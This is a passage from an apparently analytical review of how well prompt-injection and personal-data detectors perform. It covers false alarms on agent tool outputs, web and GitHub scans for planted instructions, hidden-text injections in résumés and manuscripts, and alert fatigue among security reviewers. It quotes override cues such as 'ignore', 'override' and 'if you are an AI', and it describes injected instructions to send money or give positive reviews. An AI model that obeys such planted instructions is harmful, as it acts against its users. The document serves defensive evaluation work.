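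A detector's false alarm rate on ordinary text did not reliably predict its rate on tool outputs. Liu also ran the detectors on 7,504 passages from software documentation, business emails and web pages. Qualifire Sentinel flagged 18.2% of these passages and ProtectAI v2 flagged 3.8%, but on AgentDojo's outputs ProtectAI v2 raised over 30 times as many false alarms as Qualifire Sentinel.

The two agent benchmarks agreed much better with each other. Their rank correlation for false alarms was 0.67, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. About five out of six pairs of detectors came in the same order on both. But the false-alarm rates still changed a lot from one benchmark to the other. Prismor's rose from 6.5% to 46.2%, while Prompt Guard 1's fell from 31.9% to 4.8%. An operator could use one benchmark to rule out the worst detectors, but would need tool outputs from its own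 agent to estimate a false-alarm rate.

Even the detectors with the best results could stop some harmless long tasks. A detector that raises no false alarms in 339 outputs could still have a true rate as high as 0.9%. Horizon-Labs flagged 0.7% of the τ-bench outputs, and at that rate it would stop 13% of harmless tasks with twenty outputs. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 model raised no false alarms on either benchmark, but its true rate could still be up to about 0.2%, which would stop 3% of such tasks. These limits assume that the outputs are independent, but many of the tasks read the same simulated data.

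Liu tested only downloadable detectors, so the table includes no commercial services. Liu also left out the Deepset and FMOPS classifiers, which flagged every passage of software documentation.

### What a flag does to a running agent

Replay shows which outputs a detector flags, but not what the agent does next. If a system drops the password confirmation and carries on, the agent might still pay the bill. Even so, tests with running agents suggest that the losses are large.

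Debenedetti and colleagues used a ProtectAI classifier to check every tool output and halted the agent at the first flag. When the data contained attacks, GPT-4o completed 21% of tasks with the classifier, down from 50% without it. They attributed the drop to false alarms, but correct flags must have caused some of it, because halting the agent on a real injection also leaves the user's task unfinished.

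*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that ProtectAI's classifier flagged 28.4% of AgentDojo's clean tool outputs, close to Liu's 30.1%, and reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 64% to 30%. The paper's own method asks an LLM to find the injected text and removes only that text. With GPT-4.1 in that role, the agent completed 72% of its tasks, more than with no defence, because the agent still received the rest of each output.

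AgentDojo's outputs are simpler than many that real agents read. They are mostly plain text and rarely contain an instruction that the agent should follow, such as a login prompt on a checkout page. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 longer tasks with realistic web pages, and each task includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party. The next table gives the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed.

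| Detector | No attack | Under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| ProtectAI | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |

Hao Li, who led this work, also helped create PIGuard, so PIGuard's poor result did not come from a rival. Li, Wen and colleagues attribute the losses to detectors that cannot tell helpful instructions from malicious ones, but task length could explain most of the losses. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average. If errors were independent and occurred at the false-positive rates from AgentDojo, only about 8% of tasks that long would avoid a false alarm.

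Prompt Guard 2 had almost no false alarms in Liu's replay and did no harm here when there was no attack. Under attack, it cut the share of tasks completed by more than half while stopping only about a quarter of the attacks that would have succeeded. When it correctly flagged an output, the system discarded all of it, including information that the agent needed. A company that discards whole outputs should therefore count the harm from correct flags as well as false ones.

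### Recall when false alarms must be rare

At its default threshold, PIGuard caught 73% of the AgentDojo injections and flagged 20% of the harmless outputs in the same test. Liu then raised each detector's threshold until it flagged 1% of the harmless texts. The table includes a third test, BIPIA, with attacks hidden in emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
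|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

PIGuard had the highest recall of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA and the third lowest on AgentDojo. The rank correlation between these two tests was 0.01, so a detector's rank on one did not predict its rank on the other. The correlation between AgentDojo and τ-bench was 0.28, which could be due to chance with only fifteen detectors. People choose detectors by such scores. Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* (2025) called PIGuard effective against indirect injections based on its results on BIPIA's emails and tables.

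The AgentDojo column is less precise than it looks because its 585 harmless outputs are really 195 outputs, each counted once for each of three attacks. A 1% limit on false alarms therefore allows a false alarm on only one of the 195. Liu also tested the LLM Llama 3.1 8B as a judge. The 95% interval for its 55% recall was wide, from 27% to 75%, because a few harmless outputs with high scores determined the threshold.

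The 195 harmless outputs in this test were also relatively easy, because they exclude the clean versions of outputs that can carry an attack. PIGuard flagged 20% of the 195, and its total for all 339 clean outputs implies that it flagged about 42% of the 144 excluded ones. A threshold based on all 339 could have lowered its recall even further.

The attacks were fixed texts from public collections, so an attacker who adapts to the detector could get more attacks through. All of AgentDojo's attacks are instructions to take an action, such as sending money. BIPIA also includes injected instructions to do an unrelated task, and these were the hardest to catch. PIGuard caught 93% of them, Prompt Guard 1 caught 39%, and no other detector or judge caught more than 20%.

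Liu gave each judge the tool output and the user's request, which an ordinary detector does not see. The judges caught 54% to 78% of the injections on the two agent benchmarks, fewer than Horizon-Labs or Wolf Defender did. Shi and colleagues got much better results from larger models. On AgentDojo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini each flagged fewer than 1% of clean outputs and missed fewer than 1% of injections.

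Model size probably explains much of the difference. Within one family of models, Shi and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter version missed 27% of injections, or 16% if it reasoned first, while a 32-billion-parameter version had almost no misses or false alarms. Instructions matter too. When they added a definition of prompt injection to GPT-3.5's instructions, its misses fell from 60% to 16%, but its false alarms rose from 0.06% to 11%.

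### What the training data explains

To find out why PIGuard did so well on BIPIA, Liu searched PIGuard's published training data for text from the benchmarks. The data contained 1,116 full BIPIA inputs, including 31% of the clean emails and 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half. It contained none of the attacks in the test half, which Liu used for the scores above. PIGuard's developers had followed normal practice, but the test attacks came from the same source as the training attacks and appeared in the same kinds of documents, so the 95.1% is weak evidence of how well PIGuard handles unfamiliar text.

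The same training data allowed a more direct test of whether training on an attack helps PIGuard catch it. The data included 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks that Liu later put into τ-bench's product names, but only as parts of short prompts. Inside the tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks that were in its training data and 55.8% of those that were not. Only nine attacks were not in the training data, so this comparison could miss a small benefit, but a large one is unlikely.

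Horizon-Labs's developers trained it on documents and tool responses with planted instructions. It had the highest recall on both agent benchmarks, although Liu found no attack text from any of the benchmarks in the five public datasets used for this training. Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs with the same form as their training inputs, and that training on the attack strings themselves matters much less.

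The comparison within PIGuard supports the second half of that conclusion better than the first. Horizon-Labs also differs from PIGuard in its underlying model, its size and the length of text it can process, so its training data may not be the only reason for its success. Sheltron's developers also used agent data, yet Sheltron caught only 20% of AgentDojo's injections. Prompt Guard 2 did well on both agent benchmarks, although its documentation mentions no such data. Liu could audit only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs because the other developers do not publish enough of their training data. Liu's search could also find only exact copies.

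### Markup and field names

AgentDojo's tools return records in YAML, a format that puts a field name before each value, such as "message" in the password example. When Liu removed the field names and ran PIGuard again, its false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while recall barely changed, from 73.1% to 74.3%. The ratio of recall to false-positive rate rose from about 4 to about 11.

Removing markup, such as the code for tables and links, from software documentation had a similar effect. PIGuard's false-positive rate dropped by more than three-quarters, to 5.6%, and ProtectAI v2's by more than half, to 4.2%. Conversely, false alarms rose when Shire and Kim wrapped harmless prompts in JSON.

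Sheltron accepts a label for the source of each text, and using the right label made an even larger difference. When Liu labelled the τ-bench outputs as tool results instead of "other", Sheltron's false-positive rate fell from 85.6% to 4.4%. An operator can make this change for free but could easily overlook it.

None of this made PIGuard or ProtectAI v2 useful at a low false-positive rate. With false positives limited to 1%, removing field names raised recall on AgentDojo from 2.1% to only 3.0% for PIGuard and from 0.5% to 13.2% for ProtectAI v2. The change moved many harmless outputs below the default threshold, but the few still above it scored higher than almost all of the attacks. A threshold high enough to let those outputs through therefore missed most attacks too.

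The correct, specific label did not help Sheltron on AgentDojo at this limit either. Its recall was 20.1% with that label and 30.3% with the generic one.

Cleaning the text also creates a risk that Liu did not test. If the detector reads a cleaned copy while the agent reads the original, an attacker could hide instructions in the part that only the agent sees.

### False alarms on retrieved documents

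Many applications search a collection of documents and add the best matches to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Ramakrishnan and Balaji, 2025) tested three layers of defence for these applications on 847 attacks and 500 harmless retrieved texts.

The first layer is partly pattern-based. It compares the meaning of each passage with known attacks and known harmless text, and also looks for words such as "ignore", "override" and "system prompt" where they do not fit the subject of the user's question. The second layer marks where each document begins and ends and tells the model to treat the text as data. The third checks the model's answer for signs that it followed an injection.

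| Defence | False alarms | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 73.2% |
| Filter | 8.2% | 41.0% |
| Filter and document markers | 6.4% | 23.4% |
| All three layers | 5.7% | 8.7% |

Most false alarms came from texts that resemble instructions, such as technical documentation describing system commands. Shire and Kim found the same weakness with harmless prompts about security. At a false alarm rate of 5.7% per retrieval, an agent that retrieved documents ten times per task would encounter at least one false alarm in 44% of its tasks, if the errors were independent.

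Adding layers usually increases false alarms, but here the rate fell, which is possible only if a later layer can cancel the filter's flags. Ramakrishnan and Balaji say that the answer check does this when the model has behaved normally. They do not explain how marking the documents could cancel a flag that the filter has already raised.

They also report that the full system kept 94.3% of the models' original performance, but they measured this partly with MMLU and HellaSwag, general tests of knowledge and common sense that involve no retrieved documents. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how often a false alarm spoils an answer. The models included 2023 versions of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, and the set of attacks was fixed. The paper also looks unfinished, with a placeholder where the funder's name should be. Given these limitations, its false-alarm rate is a rough indication at best.

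### Regexes on tool outputs

All fifteen detectors in Liu's replay are learned models, so the replay gives no error rate for a regex or keyword list. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, provides half of the missing evidence by testing the regex rules in his open-source tool, prompt-shield, on several collections of attacks with the tool's other detectors switched off.

| Collection | Attacks caught |
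|---|---|
| LLMail-Inject, attacks in emails | 978 of 1,000 (97.8%) |
| InjecAgent, attacks in tool responses | 1,796 of 2,108 (85.2%) |
| Deepset, mostly reworded attacks | 1 of 60 (1.7%) |

The same rules caught almost all the attacks in one collection and almost none in another. Most LLMail-Inject attacks explicitly tell the model to override its instructions, which is the wording the rules are written to match. On InjecAgent, the rules caught more than 95% of attempts to steal data but only 38.8% of one group of harmful requests that had no override phrase. An instruction to unlock a door or send a payment can be worded like any other request, so it gives the rules nothing distinctive to match.

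InjecAgent's tool responses all contain attacks, so they can't be used to measure how often the rules flag harmless ones. Munirathinam found 11 false alarms on 97 harmless texts from AgentDojo, but those texts were task descriptions, not tool outputs. Rules that match only override phrases would probably pass "Password updated." and most other routine confirmations, so they might raise fewer false alarms than PIGuard or ProtectAI v2. Testing this would take little effort or compute, since Liu's code is public and the replay needs no LLM.

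## Scans of the web and of training data

People who build a benchmark choose how many attacks or phone numbers it contains, but in real text the rate can be tiny. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web pages for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections. The pages were about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public web archive.

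### Nine false alarms per million pages

Khodayari and colleagues collected phrases from research papers, security blogs and published attacks, then generated variants by swapping words, such as "commands" for "instructions". They judged learned classifiers too expensive for so much text. The search also covered HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends before a page and browsers do not display.

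| Unit | Matched | Confirmed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | 27,860 | 12,075 | 43% |
| Pages | 20,350 | 9,676 | 48% |
| Hosts (site addresses) | 999 | 285 | 29% |

The phrases flagged 10,674 harmless pages, or about nine per million, which is close to the false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 that Axelsson thought an intrusion detector needed. But slightly more than half of the flagged pages were harmless, because the phrases matched real injections on only eight pages per million.

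The true precision on page text is probably lower than 48%. Khodayari and colleagues counted all 5,408 matches in headers as injections without reading them, because they assumed such phrases have no ordinary use there. The assumption is reasonable, since most of these headers have names such as "X-AI", but it sets the precision for that part of the data at 100%. Without the header matches, 6,667 of 22,452 matches are confirmed injections, or about 30%. They do not report this figure, which is calculated from their counts, but it is more relevant to an application that passes only the page to its model.

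A few site owners also strongly affect the page count. One template, a command for the model to ignore its instructions and tell a story, appeared on 1,463 pages from just two hosts. Without those pages, page-level precision would have been about 43%.

### How reviewers separated injections from text about injections

For each match, Khodayari and colleagues saved the surrounding 1,000 characters and the match's position in the page's code. They grouped matches with the same phrase, surroundings and position, since many sites repeat a line on every page. Reviewers read a random sample of 1,000 groups to identify common false alarms, then gave the same labels to other matches with the same HTML tags, URL parameters and page topic. For the remaining sites, they opened typical pages in a browser, prioritized hidden text, and read the remaining matches individually. They counted a match as an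 injection if it worked as an instruction to an AI system.

The false alarms included tutorials, documentation, examples of source code, and news articles about prompt injection. Khodayari and colleagues do not report the number of each. Labelling in groups saved a great deal of reading, but it meant that one mistake could affect many entries. A real injection in the same kind of HTML as a group of tutorials could have received their label. Two reviewers divided the work and cross-checked a sample of 200 entries from each half, but the paper does not report how often they agreed.

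The most common template among the confirmed injections is an instruction to return random numbers, and thousands of other injections are objections to AI companies copying the site. Khodayari and colleagues also ran their phrases through two search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387 injections from 31,206 matches. Only 13 of these injections were requests for secrets or a system prompt. A company concerned only about stolen data would have to read about 2,400 matches for each relevant one.

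Many injections also fail when they reach a model. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 language models to summarise 100 of the pages. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs when they received plain text, and less often when they received the page's code. Under the earlier cost rule, a 3.9% success rate would make the average cost of a miss about a twenty-fifth of the damage from a successful injection.

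Google described a similar scan of Common Crawl in *AI threats in the wild*, published in April 2026. Its staff first searched for popular phrases such as "if you are an AI" and found that most matches came from research papers, educational posts and security articles. They therefore had Gemini, Google's LLM, judge the purpose of the suspicious text and whether it fitted the rest of the page. People then reviewed the results.

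Google published no counts, so its post doesn't show how much Gemini improved precision. The post reports that malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but without counts, that could mean a few extra pages or thousands. The figure covers only injections that use the phrases on Google's list.

### The same method on GitHub

A similar list did much worse on GitHub, the site where programmers share code and report bugs. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched a month of GitHub posts for 3,721 phrases. After they removed text written by AI review tools and by each project's owners, 123 matches remained. Only seven were real, a precision of 6%.

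| Cause of the false alarm | Matches |
|---|---|
| Ordinary English, such as "return exactly" | 53 |
| Vulnerability reports and security discussions | 29 |
| Tests of input filters and injection detectors | 12 |
| Anti-AI notices, checklists, games and others | 22 |

By Nakibly and Babo's count, 41 of the 116 false alarms were people discussing, quoting or testing prompt injection. Their conclusion describes the false alarms in general this way, but the largest group consists of coincidental matches, some of which a stricter list would avoid. Security discussions are harder to exclude, as the benchmarks of harmless security prompts showed.

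For their main study, Nakibly and Babo searched for hidden text, whatever its wording. A GitHub post can contain an HTML comment, which the website never displays but an AI agent usually receives with the rest of the post. The table shows how they narrowed down posts from August 2025 to September 2026.

| Step | Posts remaining |
|---|---|
| All posts in the study | 142.7 million |
| Posts with hidden text, excluding known bots' markers | 4,902,477 |
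| Flagged by a fast LLM | 34,448 |
| Kept by a stronger LLM | 13,141 |
| Left after removing text from project templates | 5,251 |
| Confirmed by people | 2,281 |

Two LLMs in sequence reached a precision of only 17%. A program that used no model then raised it to 43% by removing hidden text that matched the project's templates, which GitHub copies into each new post along with any hidden instructions. The LLMs could not have made this comparison because they never saw the templates. Noumi and colleagues recommend using this kind of independent evidence for a second check.

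In most of the confirmed posts, projects were giving instructions to their own agents. Only 43 were attacks, or one per 3.3 million posts scanned. Among the posts left after the template check, the stronger LLM had labelled 1,019 as attacks, and the reviewers agreed with 32 of those labels. The other 987 amount to about seven false alarms per million posts, slightly fewer than the phrase list produced on web pages. But precision was 3%, compared with 48% on the web, because attacks on GitHub were about 27 times rarer than injections on the web.

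### Regexes on a training corpus

Developers also scan the text used to train language models. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) tested regexes on the Pile, a public training corpus of 383 billion tokens. They ruled out Presidio and other model-based tools as too slow for a corpus of that size. Privacy Filter would take about 24 years to scan the Pile on one machine without a graphics processor, at the speed Sadani and Kumar measured.

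Subramani and colleagues developed R&R ("regexes and rules") from WIMBD, a set of regexes from an earlier project called *What's In My Big Data?*. They checked 1,750 detections by hand, 250 for each type of data that each set covers. The table gives the results for R&R. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Type of data | Detections in the Pile | Estimated real items | Implied precision | Real items in the sample |
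|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 16,389,977 | 12,623,478 | 77% | 214 of 250 |
| IP addresses | 7,801,628 | 4,411,309 | 57% | 127 of 250 |
| US phone numbers | 1,275,862 | 278,332 | 22% | 61 of 250 |
| US phone numbers with +1 | 172,326 | 28,987 | 17% | 81 of 250 |

Of the sampled numbers with the country code, 32% were real, but the estimate for the whole corpus implies 17%. Subramani and colleagues sampled academic text, dialogue, web pages, prose and other material separately, so the gap probably arises because the sample and the corpus contain different proportions of each type. Each sample is also small, so chance could move its result by several percentage points.

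An email address contains an @ sign and a domain, which few other strings do, but a phone number without punctuation is only ten digits. For example, 2147483647 appears often in code and technical discussions because it is the largest value that many programs can store as an ordinary whole number. It also looks like a Dallas phone number, because 214 is a Dallas area code. Similarly, a software version such as 2.0.1.10 has the same form as an IP address, which identifies a device on a network.

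WIMBD's precision on phone numbers was close to zero. Subramani and colleagues made several changes to improve on it:

- A match cannot have another digit after it, which excludes the first ten digits of a longer number.
- The area code and the next three digits must be valid in the North American numbering system.
- The 20 characters before the match cannot contain a word such as "isbn", "patent" or "serial".
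- The text before the match must contain enough letters, which excludes long tables of numbers.
- A short list excludes known look-alikes, including 2147483647, 1234567890 and the first ten digits of pi.

R&R was significantly more precise than WIMBD for email addresses and phone numbers. For IP addresses, the difference could be due to chance.

Some of the new rules must also cause misses. The list of forbidden words includes the "#" sign, so the rule as described would discard the number in "Phone #: 214-555-0142". The audit could not detect these misses because it covered only what the detectors flagged.

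### What the errors do to a cleaned corpus

Masking everything that R&R flagged in the Pile would remove about 17.3 million real items and 8.3 million harmless strings. Even at ten tokens each, the harmless strings would make up only 0.02% of the corpus. Most of the damage would be in code, catalogues and technical writing, where a model might learn that a constant or version number is a masked phone number or IP address. Deleting every document that contains a flag would remove far more useful text.

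Personal data that a detector misses stays in the training set, where the model can learn it. Subramani and colleagues tested this on the Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile. For each of the 483 real items in their sample, they gave the models up to 80 tokens of the preceding text. The largest model they tested completed 13.6% of all items exactly and almost 20% of the email addresses, while the smallest completed 2.7% of all items. The rate could differ for items that a detector misses, since their format may be unusual.

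By the earlier cost rule, masking US phone numbers with R&R is worthwhile if leaving a real one in the corpus does more than 3.6 times as much harm as masking a harmless number. That seems likely in most text, despite R&R's precision of 22%. The case for WIMBD's phone detector is much weaker. Subramani and colleagues report that Dolma's developers used WIMBD to clean the corpus, on which the OLMo language models were trained. Dolma contains different text from the Pile, but many of the strings they removed as phone numbers may have been something else.

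### How much the format matters

The effect of format is clearer in searches for leaked API keys, which programs use like passwords to access online services. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) scanned about 10 million websites for the keys of 14 services. They could test each possible key by trying it on the service, whereas a program that finds a possible Social Security number has no such test.

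| Service | Candidates | Working keys | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 1.9 million | 119 | 0.006% |
| Stripe | 654 | 277 | 42% |
| Telegram | 219 | 186 | 85% |
| All 14 services | about 2 million | 1,748 | 0.09% |

The GitHub pattern accepts any 40-character string of digits and the letters a to f, and websites also use such strings for session numbers and file fingerprints. A Telegram key is a number, a colon and a longer code, which rarely occur together by accident. Leaving out GitHub and Cloudflare, whose pattern was also too broad, raises the share of working keys from 0.09% to 21%, so the overall figure is a poor guide to the other twelve patterns.

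The share of working keys also understates the pattern's precision, because many of the Stripe candidates were real keys that their owners had already cancelled. The pattern recognised these correctly, although they no longer posed a risk.

### How common the targets are

Personal data is common in chat logs. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), an LLM classified 34.5% of 1.24 million user messages as containing personal information. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports personal data in 22% of conversation turns and 35% of whole conversations. The most frequent kinds were locations, details about family or friends, and health.

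Patterns cannot find most of this information, and identifiers with a fixed format are much rarer. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found personal health information in about 21% of roughly 179,000 ChatGPT conversations, but direct clinical identifiers, such as patient numbers, in only 632 (0.35%). A detector with the 90% recall and 2.8% false-positive rate from the support-message example would have a precision of 94% at a base rate of 34.5%, but only 10% at 0.35%.

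Automated classifiers produced at least two of these base rates, so those rates include the classifiers' errors. A few mistakes hardly affect a rate of 34.5%, but a false-positive rate of 0.35% would be enough to account for all 632 clinical identifiers.

The best measurement of injections in production traffic comes from résumé screening. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ. Their detector flagged 2,030 of them, or 1.03%, for text that was invisible to people but readable by software. They call this a lower bound, but the detector's estimated precision was 86%, so it correctly flagged about 0.9% of the résumés and missed an unknown number of others.

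More than 90% of the hidden texts contained no instruction. They were lists of skills, invented experience or copied job requirements, meant to improve an applicant's match. Zhang and colleagues count these as injections, but under the narrower definition, which requires an instruction to the model, the rate is about one résumé in 1,400.

| Text | What researchers counted | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|
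| Résumés | Any hidden text intended to influence screening | 1 in 100 |
| Résumés | Hidden instructions | 1 in 1,400 |
| GitHub posts | Hidden text addressed to AI agents | 1 in 63,000 |
| Web pages | Injections with a known phrase | 1 in 124,000 |
| GitHub posts | Attacks in hidden text | 1 in 3.3 million |

The earlier million-input example used a rate of one in 10,000, which is within this very wide range. None of these scans covers prompts that people type into chatbots. The rates also change over time. On GitHub, the share of new posts with hidden text for agents more than doubled between June and September 2026, while attacks showed no clear trend.

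The definition of an injection also affects recall. Zhang and colleagues ran three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 of the résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text.

| Detector | Hits | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 7 | 5 | 58% | 7% |
| PromptGuard | 5 | 6 | 46% | 5% |
| DataSentinel | 87 | over 9,000 | 0.9% | 87% |

PromptArmor had missed fewer than 1% of the injections in AgentDojo when it used a strong LLM. In the résumés it missed 93%, mainly because a hidden list of programming languages reads like any other part of a résumé. DataSentinel, a language model fine-tuned to detect injections, flagged almost everything. Its precision was below the base rate of 1%, so a résumé it flagged was slightly less likely to contain hidden text than one chosen at random.

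### Why recall remains unknown

Scans can measure precision well because reviewers need to read only the flagged items, which in the web scan were 20,350 of 1.2 billion pages. The same review also gives the false-positive rate, since almost every page is harmless. But recall depends on the number of injections on pages nobody read. If the phrases found only half of the injections, the true base rate would be 16 pages per million instead of 8, while precision and the false-positive rate would hardly change.

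Finding injections by reading a random sample of pages is impractical. At the measured rate, a reviewer would have to read about 124,000 pages to find one. At two minutes a page, that would take more than 4,000 hours, or about two working years.

The problem remains even at a base rate of 1%. Zhang and colleagues ran two detectors on 62,029 résumés. One uses rules about font size, colour and visibility to find hidden text, which an LLM then reads. The other asks a model to compare an image of each page with the text that software extracts from it.

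| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Rule-based detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Image-based detector only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

Based on these samples, the two detectors together found about 724 real cases, and the rule-based detector found 683 of them (94%). But reviewers found no cases in 100 unflagged résumés, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 3%, or about 1,800 missed cases. The rule-based detector's recall could therefore be anywhere from 27% to 94%. If reviewers had read 3,000 unflagged résumés and found no cases, the lower limit would rise to about 87%.

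The rule-based detector caught 517 of the 558 real cases that the image-based detector found, which gives another estimate of its recall, 93%. This estimate would be fair if the two detectors missed cases independently. However, both search only for text that people cannot see, so both would miss an instruction in plain view.

Scans that rely on phrase lists can miss the same kinds of injection. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) identified 18 research papers with concealed instructions to AI reviewers by searching for wording such as "GIVE A POSITIVE REVIEW", and its author expects there were more. Khodayari and colleagues note that their list can miss injections in other languages, in images or in unfamiliar wording. A website could also show an injection only to AI agents and send Common Crawl a clean page, in which case a scan of the archive would not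 find it.

Subramani and colleagues measured only the precision of personal-data detectors, partly because finding missed items would require a large team of annotators to read whole documents. This would also raise an ethical problem, because every annotator would see the personal data that the detectors are supposed to protect.

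## Studies of people who review alerts

The cost calculations assumed that a reviewer can settle any flag in two minutes. In practice, people leave alerts unread, dismiss them without looking closely, or study them and still reach the wrong answer. All three are called alert fatigue, although their causes differ. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, defines alert fatigue by three quantities: the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision, the share of harmless alerts that analysts call malicious, and the decline in the quality of analysts' decisions. Hiring more analysts would leave fewer alerts unread, but it would not help an analyst who looks at a real attack and fails to recognise it.

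Most of the evidence comes from security operations centres (SOCs), where teams monitor an organisation's networks for break-ins, and from experiments in which people search images for rare objects. Some direct evidence from LLM systems comes from coding agents. None of these studies involved people reviewing flags from a personal-data or prompt-injection detector, so how well the findings apply to those detectors depends on how similar the work is.

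### What analysts count as a false positive

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 SOC staff online and then interviewed 21 people at seven centres, five of them in Britain. Managers passed on the invitations, so the sample was not random. Of the 20 surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often report an attack when there is none, and 12 found the number of alerts from most intrusion detectors overwhelming.

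The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate. Most of the alarms in that estimate were what another analyst called benign triggers, where a rule correctly matches its target but the activity has a legitimate explanation. For example, a rule may flag an outdated version of Java that a company has knowingly kept. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table", and every sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a command that deletes part of a database. The analysts could not switch the rule off because it also catches real attacks.

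A company's own published phone number would be a benign trigger for a personal-data detector. The detector correctly identifies a phone number, but redacting it protects nobody. Better patterns cannot remove such alerts when nothing in the text shows that the match is harmless.

The distinction may also explain why two interview studies seem to disagree. In the earlier one, Kokulu and colleagues interviewed 18 SOC staff, who did not consider false positives a significant problem. Analysts who use "false positive" only for alerts caused by a faulty tool can report few of them and still spend most of the day on harmless alerts.

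Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, counted these three categories in 115.6 million network alerts from a supercomputing centre in Illinois. Benign triggers made up 49% of the alerts, failed attacks at least 27%, and alerts connected with a successful attack only 0.01%. The centre's network is unusually open to outside researchers, so the proportions may differ at an ordinary company. The 0.01% is a share of alerts, not of attacks, and a single attack can produce many alerts. In November 2021, an intruder took over one server and used it to attack other machines, which set off about 1,100 alerts.

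### Too little time and too little trust

The Illinois centre, which has nine security staff, received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. If all nine had done nothing else for eight hours, they would have had between two and eleven seconds for each alert. Since 2020, software has handled some of the alerts automatically, for instance by blocking the sender's address, but staff still could not read most of the rest individually. In a talk on this work, Yang (2024) cited a 2021 survey of 2,303 security staff, 51% of whom felt their team was overwhelmed.

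Time pressure may also affect how people judge the alerts they do read. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, gave 12 analysts at one European SOC half an hour to judge six real cases from their own network with their usual tools. The analysts gave the right verdict in 60 of 72 decisions (83%), but a correct reason in only 22. Many complained of missing information, although nearly all of it was in the logs or the company's device database.

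The 83% is less impressive than it sounds because four of the six cases were false alarms, so an analyst who dismissed everything would have scored 67%. On the two real threats, the analysts gave 19 correct answers out of 24. One entry in the answer key is also doubtful. Moosmann and colleagues list an alert about a Windows connectivity check as a false alarm, but they call it a true one in a footnote, because the machine should never have made such a check.

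No group had more time, so the study cannot separate the effect of the time limit from that of the cases' difficulty. One of the three weakest analysts finished in 18 minutes and expressed high confidence. The conditions were easier than daily work because a third of the cases were real and the analysts knew that researchers would check their answers.

False alarms can also make people distrust a detector. Alahmadi and colleagues give the example of the American retailer Target, whose new malware detector spotted an intrusion in 2013. A team in Bangalore passed the alarm to the team in Minneapolis, which took no action. Target's staff had also switched off the tool's automatic deletion of malicious files. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, most security operations centers (SOCs), like Target, avoid automatic responses because false alarms have made them distrust their tools.

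This evidence is only suggestive, because interviews and one famous breach cannot show how many more alarms people would have investigated if the tool had been more precise. Some pressures also discourage analysts from dismissing alarms. Analysts who monitor networks for paying clients told Alahmadi and colleagues that they tend to pass on anything suspicious because they fear looking incompetent or incurring a fine. As a result, the client gets more false alarms and fewer misses.

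### Missing what is rare

People also miss rare targets while looking straight at them. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search simulated luggage for forbidden objects. When the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to the summary in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

The best evidence that experts at work miss more targets when targets are rare comes from breast screening. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 cancers and 50 healthy cases to a hospital's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in one session, where half were cancers. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that they missed 12% of the cancers in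 that session, compared with 30% in the clinic. The cancers were the same, so their difficulty cannot explain the gap, though radiologists may also concentrate harder in a special session.

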